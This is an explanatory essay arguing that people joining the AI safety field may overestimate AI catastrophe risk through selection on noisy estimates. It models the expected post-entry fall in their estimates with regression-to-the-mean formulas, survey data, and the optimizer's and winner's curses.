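# Regression to the mean in AI catastrophe estimates after people join the AI safety field

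## The prediction and the gap it tries to explain

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in the field tend to give higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than other AI experts do. Part of the reason may be statistical. Anyone's estimate of this risk contains some error, and people who overestimate it have a stronger motive to join the field than people who underestimate it. Entrants (people who have decided to join) would then start with estimates that are too high on average, and what they learn afterwards should bring their estimates down towards those of the population they came from.

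### Regression to the mean

The prediction applies an idea that Francis Galton described in 1886, when he compared the heights of parents with those of their grown children. Very tall parents had children who were also taller than average, but only by about two thirds as much. The children of very short parents were likewise closer to the average than their parents. Very tall children also had parents who were, on average, shorter than they were, so the pattern was not caused by a force pulling each generation towards average height. It appears whenever two measurements agree imperfectly and someone selects people for an extreme value on one of them.

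Suppose a thousand students take a test and average 60. Their teacher gives the top hundred, who averaged 80, a second test of the same difficulty. Each first score reflected both ability and luck on the day. The top hundred were, on average, abler and luckier than the rest, but their luck does not carry over. If ability and luck contributed equally to the spread of scores, the group will average about 70 on the second test, though no student has got worse. A hundred students chosen at random would average about 60 on both tests.

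The decision to join the AI safety field corresponds to the teacher's cut-off, and a later, better-informed estimate corresponds to the second test. A student's luck changes on the second test even without studying, but an entrant who learns nothing new can keep the same error for decades, so the predicted fall in estimates depends on learning. The same arithmetic explains the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than estimated.

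### Noise, persistent differences and log-odds

The "mean" in question belongs to the reference population: the people who could have joined the field, whether or not they did. A person's estimate can depart from that population's average for two kinds of reason, which gives a simple decomposition:

estimate = population average + persistent difference + estimation noise

Estimation noise is error that more learning would remove. For example, someone who has read one alarming essay and none of the replies may hold an estimate that the replies would lower. A persistent difference remains even after learning. Two people can read everything and still disagree because they began with different priors, or because only one of them counts a peaceful loss of human control as a catastrophe. Only the noise should fade after people join the field, so how far the average falls depends on how much of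 the spread between people is noise. An error shared by the whole population is different because correcting it would move the estimates of entrants and everyone else together.

Log-odds are a better scale than percentages for comparing these estimates, because evidence of a given strength always moves log-odds by the same amount. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.94 and 25% has −1.10. By Bayes' rule, a fact that is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not triples the odds, which adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds wherever a person starts. In percentages, the same fact moves one person from 5% to 14% and another from 25% to 50%. The midpoint between 5% and 25% is about 12% in log-odds, compared with 15% in percentages.

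### What the surveys found

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Disempowerment means, roughly, that humanity loses control of its future, whether or not anyone dies. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%.

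Among AI researchers at large, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is 5%. The figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 edition, which 2,778 authors from six leading AI publication venues answered. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction. The most general asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and its 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. One of the other wordings produced a median of 10%. Nearly all respondents also estimated the probability of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, assuming that machines would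 one day outperform humans at every task. The median was 5% and the mean was 9%.

A 2024 edition of the survey exists, but its results do not seem to have been published. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, wrote in October 2025 that they were coming soon. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. The 5% is therefore three years old, and opinion may have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. This comparison only hints at a change in opinion, because the two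 questions differ and neither is about the probability of catastrophe.

The 2023 answers also varied widely, with the middle 90% of replies to the general question running from 0% to 70% by Kauk's count. An answer of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so anyone who averages on that scale must first replace the zeros with some small number, and the number chosen affects the result. Medians avoid this problem because converting answers to log-odds doesn't change their order.

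More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public in successive waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2% if AI progress is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. There is no unconditional forecast, but it would presumably lie between these figures, as long as experts expect middling progress to carry a middling risk.

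| | Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI authors, October 2023 | Panel experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Death of over 10% of people within five years |
| Cause | Any | AI | AI |
| Deadline | 2100 | None | 2100 |
| Assumed AI progress | None | None | Slow or rapid |
| Median | 25% | 5% | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
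| Median in log-odds | −1.10 | −2.94 | −3.89 (slow), −2.20 (rapid) |

The summit attendees' estimate is 1.85 higher in log-odds than the AI authors', which means their odds are about six times as high. But the two groups answered different questions, and correcting for the differences would change the gap in opposite directions. The AI authors' question had no deadline, which should make their figure higher than a forecast for 2100 alone, so matching the deadlines would widen the gap. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, so restricting it to AI would narrow the gap. The panel's estimates allow a rough correction for this second difference. Its median expert attributed about two thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress. Two thirds is the better guide because summit attendees expected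 fast progress (their median date for AI able to automate over 90% of jobs was 2033). Applying it would reduce their 25% to about 17%, still more than three times the AI authors' median.

The surveys asked about different events, and no such correction is available for that difference. A future in which AI systems run everything and nobody dies counts as a catastrophe in the summit survey and the authors' survey but not in the panel's, while a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest in charge counts only in the panel's. People also interpreted the same question differently. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, while another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

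The gap is smaller where different groups have answered the same question at the same time. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. The gap between the AI experts and the existential-risk experts is 0.48 in log-odds, about a quarter of the 1.85 between the 2023 and 2026 surveys. Only 15 existential-risk experts took part, and the 95% interval around their median runs from 1.9% to 14%, so the true gap could be much larger or absent. Still, this result is a reason not to treat 1.85 as a measure of how far AI safety people differ from their colleagues, since some of it comes from differences in wording and some from the time between the surveys.

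### Knowledge, error or membership

The people who ran the summit survey described the respondents as self-selected and the sample as probably tilted towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. They also published only the answers of those who consented, which filtered the results further. One commenter objected that the guest list leaned heavily towards a single cluster of opinion within the field, and another pointed out that any group of AI safety leaders is inherently selected for high concern.

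High estimates also appear in self-selected groups whose members need not work in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, answering an adapted version of the general question from the 2023 survey, gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event. The paper attributes the difference from AI researchers' estimates partly to self-selection, along with changes in wording and the two years between the surveys.

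The AI authors look less affected. Grace notes that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and that only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. AI authors are therefore a usable stand-in for the reference population, though an imperfect one because entrants also come from philosophy, policy and other fields.

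Self-selection does not by itself show that anyone is mistaken. People who think a disease is dangerous are more likely to study it, and they may be right. The surveys are compatible with at least three explanations of the gap.

According to the knowledge account, entrants' estimates are higher because they already understood the risk better than others in the reference population when they decided to join. The low median among AI authors does not refute this, since Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting.

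On the error account, people who joined the field were no better informed than others, but those whose estimates were pushed up by random error were more likely to join. Many AI authors would be sympathetic to this account. Of those asked in 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks are largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. But the question was about people in general, and AI authors are not neutral judges of worries about their own work.

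According to the membership account, people join the field with roughly ordinary estimates, then raise them because of their colleagues, their reading lists and their wish to see their own work as important.

A test of the prediction would follow entrants and measure their post-entry drift, the average change in their estimates between the decision to join and some later date. The error account implies that estimates will fall and the membership account implies that they will rise, so the direction of drift would distinguish the two if only one is at work. If both are, their effects may cancel. The knowledge account implies no drift, but so does a persistent difference such as a higher prior or a broader definition of catastrophe, so the test cannot distinguish the knowledge account from a persistent difference.

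A comparison group of people who did not join the field helps to remove changes that affect everyone, such as news of a sudden advance in AI. But under the knowledge account, outsiders who later learn what entrants already knew should raise their estimates, which would close the gap even if no entrant had been wrong. A shrinking gap therefore supports the error account only if entrants' estimates fall relative to what shared news alone would have led them to believe.

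Deciding between the error account and the membership account takes a record of what people believed when they joined the field, which a survey taken at a single date doesn't provide. Many of the summit's attendees had presumably spent years in the field by February 2026. If the error account is right, they joined with higher estimates, and some of the fall had already happened by the time they gave their 25%. If the membership account is right, they joined with lower estimates.

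## How large the drift should be

If the error account is right, we can calculate the size of the fall in entrants' estimates as well as its direction. The size matters because a survey of a few dozen people could easily miss a small change. The size of the fall depends on how far entrants' estimates are above the reference population's average, how much of that excess is estimation noise, and how much of that noise later learning has removed.

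### From a threshold to a formula

Suppose that the reference population's estimates centre on 5% (−2.94 in log-odds), as the AI authors' did in 2023. Suppose also that the log-odds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation, σ, of 1, so that about two thirds of people give estimates between 2% and 13%. If everyone in the top tenth joins the field and nobody else does, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, at an estimate of 16%.

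The average entrant is somewhat above the cut-off. For a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of all values above a cut-off z is

λ = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where φ(z) is the height of the curve at the cut-off and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of people beyond it. For the top tenth the height is 0.1755 and the share is 0.1, so λ is 1.755. Entrants exceed the population average by σλ, which is also 1.755 because σ is 1. Their average log-odds are therefore −1.19, or about 23%.

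Part of this excess is noise. If noise accounts for half of the variance between people, someone whose log-odds are 2 above the average owes 1 of that to noise and 1 to a persistent difference, on average. More generally, the expected noise in an estimate is the noise share multiplied by the estimate's distance from the population average. Averaged over all entrants, this comes to the noise share times σλ. If learning then removes a fraction k of the noise,

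post-entry drift = −k × noise share × σλ

With a noise share of one half and full learning, entrants' average log-odds drift by −0.88, from −1.19 to −2.07. This is equivalent to a fall in probability from 23% to 11%.

| Noise share | At entry | Half the noise removed | All the noise removed | Drift in log-odds after full learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 23% | 20% | 16% | −0.44 |
| One half | 23% | 16% | 11% | −0.88 |
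| One (no persistent differences) | 23% | 11% | 5% | −1.76 |

Entrants' estimates return all the way to the population's 5% only if every difference between people is noise. The table also shows that the noise share can't be worked out from drift alone. A fall from 23% to 16% could mean that a quarter of the variance was noise and entrants have corrected all of it, or that half was noise and they have corrected half of it.

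A stricter cut-off makes the fall larger, though λ grows slowly. It is 0.80 if the top half of the population joins and 2.67 if only the top 1% does. In the second case, entrants would start at 43% and fall to 17% after full learning, given a noise share of one half.

The formula gives the average fall, but some people's estimates will rise. With a noise share of one half, one entrant in twenty joined despite an error that made their estimate too low, so full learning would raise it. The people who start highest should fall furthest. An entrant at 50% would end, on average, at about 19%, and one just above the 16% cut-off at about 9%. According to *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025), researchers who study responses to a stimulus call this dependence on the starting point the "law of initial values".

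### Where the formula comes from

Medical statisticians worked out this calculation in the 1970s for studies that enrol people because of an extreme first measurement. *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination* (Linden, 2026) credits the approach to Gardner and Heady (1973) and Davis (1976). *Effect of regression to the mean in the presence of within‐subject variability* (Johnson and George, 1991) describes Gardner and Heady's model as a fixed component for each person plus a random measurement error. The fixed component corresponds to the persistent difference, and the measurement error to the estimation noise. *Regression to the mean* (Barnett and colleagues, 2005) found that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows and when researchers follow up only people with certain starting values. In the formula, the noise share captures the influence of measurement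 error, and λ captures the influence of selecting people by their starting values.

Linden (2013) checked the calculation by simulation in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*. Each run generated two years of medical costs for 10,000 patients, with an average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350, and selected the most expensive fifth in the first year. That group's average cost fell in the second year without any intervention, by $1,417 when the correlation between the two years was 0.25 and by about $473 when it was 0.75. The formula matched the simulated falls to within a dollar.

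Linden's version of the formula is σ(1 − ρ)λ, where ρ is the correlation between the two measurements. It assumes that both measurements are equally noisy, which is reasonable for medical costs but not for people who have learned something between measurements. Learning makes estimates less noisy, which brings them closer together. For this case Linden uses a more general expression from Khan and Olivier, (σ₁ − ρσ₂)λ, with a separate standard deviation for each measurement. In the example with a noise share of one half, full learning reduces the population's standard deviation from 1 to 0.71, and the correlation between first and final estimates is also 0.71. The general expression gives a fall of 0.88, which matches the drift formula. The simpler one gives 0.51, which would leave entrants at 15% instead of 11%. Predicting the drift from a correlation therefore also requires knowing how the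 spread of opinion has changed.

The general expression also allows upward drift. If opinion polarised until the population's standard deviation rose to 1.5, and early and late estimates had a correlation of 0.8, entrants' estimates would rise from 23% to about 30% while the population average stayed at 5%.

### The assumptions

The formula assumes that nobody has yet adjusted entrants' estimates for likely error. It also makes three assumptions about the population.

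The formula assumes that log-odds are normally distributed. Linden tested what happens when this kind of assumption fails, using the skewed physical health scores of 118 people who had received no treatment. Among the 34 with the worst scores, the formula implied an average improvement of 3.4 points by the second survey, but the actual improvement was 8.3 points, because these people had started further from the average than a normal distribution would imply. Estimates of AI risk could also have a long upper tail. Entrants' estimates will fall further than the formula implies if that tail consists mostly of people misled by a few alarming arguments, and less if it consists of people with firm and unusual priors.

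Another assumption is that noise and persistent differences affect entry equally, so that someone with a 30% estimate is equally likely to join whether it comes from a misreading or a settled view. This may be wrong in either direction, because someone with a settled view has had longer to plan a career change, while someone who has just read a frightening essay may be more eager to act.

The third assumption is that the population average is unbiased, so learning doesn't change it. Suppose instead that everyone starts out 0.5 too low in log-odds. Full learning would raise the population average from 5% to 8%, and entrants would fall only from 23% to 17%, because correcting the shared error offsets part of their fall. Their drift relative to the population would still be −0.88 in log-odds. This is why it helps to measure relative drift, which subtracts the change in a comparison group.

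Comparing entrants with people who stayed out of the field adds a small complication, because those who stayed out are also a selected group. In the example, their average estimate is 0.20 below the whole population's, and half of that gap is noise. If they learned as much as the entrants did, their estimates would rise by 0.10, and the entrants' drift relative to theirs would be −0.98.

### The time course

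The drift formula gives the total change by some later date. How quickly the change happens depends on how much entrants knew when they joined.

Suppose that a person's first estimate rested on n₀ pieces of evidence, each of which was an equally reliable reading of their fully informed estimate. After joining they collect n more and average everything. The old evidence now has a weight of n₀/(n₀ + n), so that fraction of the original error remains. The new evidence contains errors as well, but nobody joined because of those, so they average out across entrants. The fraction of noise removed is therefore

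k = n / (n₀ + n)

This is a standard result in Bayesian statistics. Nosedal's *Bayesian Inference for Normal Mean* derives the updated estimate of an average as a mean of the earlier estimate and the new data, weighted according to the precision of each. *Bayesian learning in practise* describes a prior as having the same effect as a certain quantity of extra data. That quantity can be measured in time, as in one of the models in *Posterior mean* (2026), so hours of reading are a reasonable unit if each hour is about equally informative.

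Suppose entrants each read about AI risk for 40 hours before deciding to join and for 10 hours a week afterward. With a noise share of one half, their average estimate would change as follows.

| Weeks after joining | Total hours of reading | Share of the original error remaining | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% | 23% |
| 2 | 60 | 67% | 19% |
| 4 | 80 | 50% | 16% |
| 12 | 160 | 25% | 14% |
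| 36 | 400 | 10% | 12% |
| No limit | No limit | 0% | 11% |

Half of the fall happens in the first four weeks, and the next 40% takes another 32. A researcher who first surveyed entrants a year after they joined would miss nearly all of it. The fall is uneven across individuals at first because the new evidence has its own errors. After four weeks, about one entrant in six would have a higher estimate than at the start.

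People who had studied the subject for longer would change more slowly. Someone who had already read for 2,000 hours would need almost four years at the same pace to halve their original error. If they had started at 23% with the same amount of noise, they would still be at about 20% after a year. They would probably start with less noise, though, because averaging more evidence leaves a smaller error, so their estimate should also fall less overall.

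Entrants may give their first estimate more weight than it deserves, which would slow everyone's drift. If they treat 40 hours of reading as 120, three quarters of the error remains after four weeks instead of half, and their average is 20% instead of 16%. New evidence may also repeat the old, which would slow the drift further. Ten essays that restate one argument provide little more evidence than one, and entrants who keep reading the people who persuaded them to join will keep some of the same errors. Johnson and George extended Gardner and Heady's model to cover a related problem in medicine, where part of the variation within a person is correlated from one measurement to the next.

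The average estimate should level off at 11% rather than keep halving its distance from 5%. Nesselroade, Stigler and Baltes (1980), in *Regression Toward the Mean and the Study of Change*, call the belief that regression repeats in this way the expectation fallacy. They take a group that scores 2 standard deviations above average on one test, where the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. If each person has a stable true score and a fresh error on every test, the group's average scores on successive tests are 2, 1, 1 and 1, not the 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 that repeated halving would give. The group was selected only on the first test, so its errors on later tests average zero. Entrants lose their error gradually, but their estimates also stop falling at the level set by their persistent differences.

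Other influences can change how the average moves over time. In one of Nesselroade and colleagues' models, people who start with an advantage keep adding to it, and the selected group first moves towards the average and then away from it. The membership account could produce the same pattern. Suppose that working among worried colleagues adds 0.02 a week to the log-odds of the entrants in the table. Their average would fall to about 17% after nine weeks, then rise, and return to 23% after 40 weeks. Surveys taken at entry and a year later would show a rise, even though early errors had been corrected as the formula implies.

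### Other reasons for joining

Risk estimates only partly determine who joins the field, so there is no sharp cut-off. People also choose jobs for the pay, for the interest of the work, and because they think they can help solve the problem. Some people who put the risk at 40% work in unrelated fields, and some who put it at 3% join a safety team because it has the best research problems.

These motives can be combined into a joining score, to which a person's estimate contributes along with everything else. Suppose that the tenth of the population with the highest scores join, and that r is the correlation between the estimate and the score. Entrants then exceed the population average by rσλ, not σλ. If r is 0.5, they start at 11% instead of 23%, and full learning with a noise share of one half takes them to about 8%. The gap is smaller than before, but learning still removes half of it.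 Hence the formula has a more general form:

post-entry drift = −k × noise share × observed gap

This form doesn't require a cut-off. People who give the same estimate have the same expected noise, whether or not they join the field, as long as their reasons for joining are unrelated to their error. The noise share of the gap is therefore the same under any entry rule, even one that doesn't favour the highest estimates. If some people who put the risk at 95% stay away because the work looks hopeless, the entrants' average will be lower, but the same fraction of the remaining gap will be noise.

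The value of σ then indicates how strongly entry depends on the estimate. A standard deviation of 1 is a convenient example, but the answers to the 2023 survey of AI authors were much more spread out. By Kauk's count, their 95th percentile was 70%, which is 3.8 above the median in log-odds. If the log-odds were normally distributed, σ would be about 2.3. That distribution would have a mean of about 15%, close to the 16.2% that Grace and colleagues reported, so 2.3 describes the upper half of the answers fairly well.

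If σ were 2.3 and the top tenth joined by estimate alone, entrants would start at 75%. For them to start at 23%, as in the example, r would have to be about 0.43, so the estimate would account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's joining scores. A strict cut-off would produce the same gap only if about half of the population joined, and far fewer do. Wide disagreement among AI researchers, together with a moderate gap between them and the AI safety field, therefore suggests that entry depends only weakly on estimates of risk. The drift need not be small, however. With a gap of 1.755 and a noise share of one half, full learning lowers entrants' log-odds by 0.88 whether σ is 1 or 2.3.

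The calculation changes if noise and persistent differences affect entry unequally. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) sets out a rule from Tallis (1965) for people selected on a weighted sum of normally distributed quantities. The average of each quantity shifts in proportion to its covariance with the sum. If noise and persistent differences have equal variance but persistent differences count twice as much towards joining, a third of the gap is noise, and full learning would take entrants from 23% to about 14%. If noise counts twice as much, two thirds of the gap is noise and they would end at about 9%.

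Recruitment can also create a gap that contains no noise. Suppose the field recruits mainly from philosophy courses, whose students have priors 0.5 higher in log-odds than the reference population. All the students share this 0.5, which persists, so only the remaining 1.255 of the total 1.755 gap comes from selection among them. If noise makes up half the variance among the students, full learning would lower entrants' estimates from 23% to 14%. In every version, the fall in log-odds equals the part of the gap that is noise multiplied by the fraction of that noise that learning has removed.

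### Averages of percentages and of log-odds

Most surveys report percentages, and an average of percentages can move differently from an average of log-odds. Suppose one entrant's estimate falls from 5% to 2% and another's rises from 50% to 55%. The average percentage rises from 27.5% to 28.5%, but the average log-odds fall from −1.47 to −1.85, equivalent to a fall from 19% to 14%. The change from 5% to 2% is only three percentage points, but it takes stronger evidence than the change from 50% to 55%.

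The difference can also create a fall without any selection. In the example population, errors of equal size in log-odds are equally common in both directions, but upward errors change percentages more. From 5%, an error of +1 gives 13% and an error of −1 gives 2%. Noise therefore raises the average percentage. At the start, the population's average log-odds correspond to 5%, but its average percentage is 7.3%. If the noise share were one half and everyone then learned enough to remove all their noise, the average percentage would fall to 6.1% while the average log-odds stayed the same. A researcher who averaged percentages might wrongly conclude that most of the errors had been alarmist.

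Medians avoid this problem in an unselected group, but among entrants they do not follow the formula exactly. Entrants bunch just above the cut-off, so their median at entry is 21%, slightly below the 23% that corresponds to their average log-odds. After full learning with a noise share of one half, both figures are about 11%. The median therefore falls by 0.77 in log-odds, and the average by 0.88.

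## The same effect in the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

People who choose between investments or bid for oil rights are prone to the same kind of overestimate, and researchers in those fields have worked out how to correct for it. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who makes unbiased estimates of several options and picks the highest should expect disappointment on average. They use "true value" to mean the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time and money, whereas the actual estimate might come from a $50,000 study. The true value corresponds to a fully informed estimate, the one a person would reach after taking in all the evidence now available.

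### Choosing the highest estimate

Their simplest example has three options, all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects, on average, 0.85 more than they will get. The choice does no harm, since the other two options are no better. As a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* points out, the decision may be good even though the naive estimate of its value is too high.

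The proof is short, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets it out clearly. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best, and write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

The first inequality holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. The last term is the error in the estimate of m, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The first term, the overestimate of the chosen option, must therefore average at least zero. It averages more than zero whenever errors can change which option has the highest estimate.

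Disappointment grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. If all the options have the same true value, it is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 2 standard deviations for thirty options.

The disappointment shrinks when the options truly differ, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen. The table in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which covers three options with evenly spaced true values, understated how much disappointment remains. After a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation, Smith and Winkler published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) still reproduces the old figures.

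| Gap between neighbouring true values | Disappointment, 2006 paper | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the analyst picks the best option almost three times in four and still overestimates it by about half a standard deviation.

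The effect is smaller when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options have equal true values and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst will choose it. If both estimates always err together, the chosen one is too high only half the time, and the analyst is not disappointed on average. Likewise, a mistake about AI risk that everyone makes equally doesn't influence who joins the field.

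### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate before choosing. The analyst starts with a prior, meaning a view of how the true values of such options usually vary, and combines it with each estimate by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior mean, the average true value to expect given that estimate. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, it is a weighted average:

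posterior mean = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + σ²(error) / σ²(true values))

This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves noisy estimates further towards the prior mean than reliable ones. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal applies it to imaginary charities whose true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, α is 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. If the errors have a standard deviation of 200, α is 0.2, and the same estimate becomes 50. Shrinkage can therefore change the ranking. A well-studied charity whose estimate falls from 100 lives to 80 would rank above a speculative one whose estimate falls from 250 to 50.

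The weight α is one minus the noise share. For entrants with a noise share of one half, shrinkage moves an estimate halfway towards the population average in log-odds, so someone at 50% moves to 19%. The drift formula gives the same figure for full learning, but learning is gradual, while shrinkage is a calculation that entrants can do immediately. If entrants had already shrunk their estimates correctly, those estimates would not predictably fall after they joined.

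Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average. A raw estimate is unbiased for a given true value, but the person choosing knows the estimate and not the true value. They need the average true value among all options that would have produced that estimate, which is the posterior mean. Selecting the option with the highest posterior mean doesn't bias it.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that the guarantee fails if the analyst's prior differs from how the true values vary. People who are unsure tend to choose a wide prior, which shrinks estimates too little and leaves some of the overestimate in place. Titotal adds that, in practice, analysts can't observe the spread of true values and the spread of errors separately, only a mixture of the two. The same is true of AI risk estimates, so working out how much of their spread is noise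 requires some other kind of evidence.

Another remedy doesn't need a prior. If each option has two independent, unbiased estimates, an analyst can use the first to choose an option and only the second to estimate its value. The second estimate's errors had no influence on the choice, so they average zero. An entrant could do something similar by setting aside the arguments that persuaded them to join and forming a new estimate from sources they had not seen. This is hard because the new sources may repeat the old arguments and the entrant will remember their first estimate.

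### Many bidders for one oil field

The decision to join the AI safety field is closer to an auction than to the optimizer's curse, in which one judge estimates many options. Many people estimate the same risk, and the most worried are the most likely to join.

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) explains it with an auction for drilling rights on a piece of land. The oil is worth the same to every company, which makes this a common-value auction. Each company gets an estimate from its own experts, and the estimates are right on average but vary widely. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is often the one whose experts overestimated the oil by the most. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes the engineers' hypothesis that a company tends to win the tracts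 it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued.

In a 1969 sale of oil drilling rights in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler also cites a study by Mead and colleagues of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico issued between 1954 and 1969. It found that 62% of the leases were dry, another 16% were unprofitable, and the average lease lost $192,128 in present value. Hendricks and colleagues examined the same sales under different assumptions and concluded that the companies would have made a profit even if real oil prices had never risen. But they also found that 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by bidding less, and that the median bidder should have cut its bids by about a third.

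Thaler distinguishes two versions of the curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, but the winner may still make a profit. The prediction about entrants concerns the milder version, so the disagreement over profits matters less here. Someone whose estimate falls from 23% to 11% was too pessimistic when they joined, but an 11% chance of catastrophe may still be ample reason to work on the problem.

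The winner's curse can appear even when bidders underestimate the value on average. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson describe 48 auctions they held among business students for jars of coins and other small objects. Every jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. So a reference population that underestimates AI risk could still supply the field with people who overestimate it. Bazerman and Samuelson conclude that overbidding is more likely when the value is more uncertain and when there are more bidders.

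A rational bidder avoids the curse by asking what the tract is worth assuming every other company bid less. Few people do this unprompted. In another experiment by Samuelson and Bazerman, students offered to buy a company whose value to its owner was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The company was worth 50% more to the buyer, and the owner, who knew its value, would accept any offer that at least matched it. Most students offered between $50 and $75. But the owner accepts an offer of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to him, so the companies sold at that price are worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Any offer above zero loses money on average for the same reason, so the best offer is nothing.

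Practice did not help much. When 69 students tried the problem 20 times, with money at stake and feedback after each attempt, only five learned to offer a dollar or less. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts regularly, did no better than students in a similar experimental auction. Even specialists neglect the correction in their own work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from the past decade of *Management Science*, which had published Smith and Winkler's article. All but two used a method prone to the winner's curse to evaluate their chosen policies.

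Potential entrants are in some ways better placed than these bidders, because they can look up what other people think before they decide. Someone who puts the risk at 50% can easily find out that the median AI author said 5%. But few will ask how much of the difference is their own error, and the experiments suggest that most people won't adjust correctly by instinct.

The auction is an imperfect match because, in a pure common-value auction, all differences between the bidders' estimates are error, which corresponds to a noise share of one. Entrants also have persistent differences, which correspond to the gaps between true values in Smith and Winkler's three-option example. The larger these differences are relative to the noise, the weaker the curse.

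### Comparing causes and choosing AI

The optimizer's curse also applies to the many people who consider several problems before settling on AI safety. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a hypothetical example in which an analysis concludes that reducing existential risk from AI has astronomical expected value. The paper argues that a funder comparing this work with other options is right to be somewhat sceptical.

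Suppose a thousand people each compare five equally valuable causes, such as AI, pandemics and global poverty, and everyone's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Each person chooses the cause with their highest estimate, so about 200 choose AI. By Smith and Winkler's figures, these 200 overestimate the value of working on AI by 1.16 on average. The other 800 must underestimate it by 0.29 on average, because the errors of the whole thousand average zero. The optimizer's curse applies to each of the 200, and the group is also selected on noise, so people with upward errors are over-represented in it. The 1.16 already includes both effects, so adding a separate allowance for the winner's curse would count the same error twice.

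A second stage of selection raises the average overestimate to about 1.7 if only the more enthusiastic half of the 200 change careers. These people chose AI after comparing it with other causes, and they also estimate its value more highly than the others who chose it.

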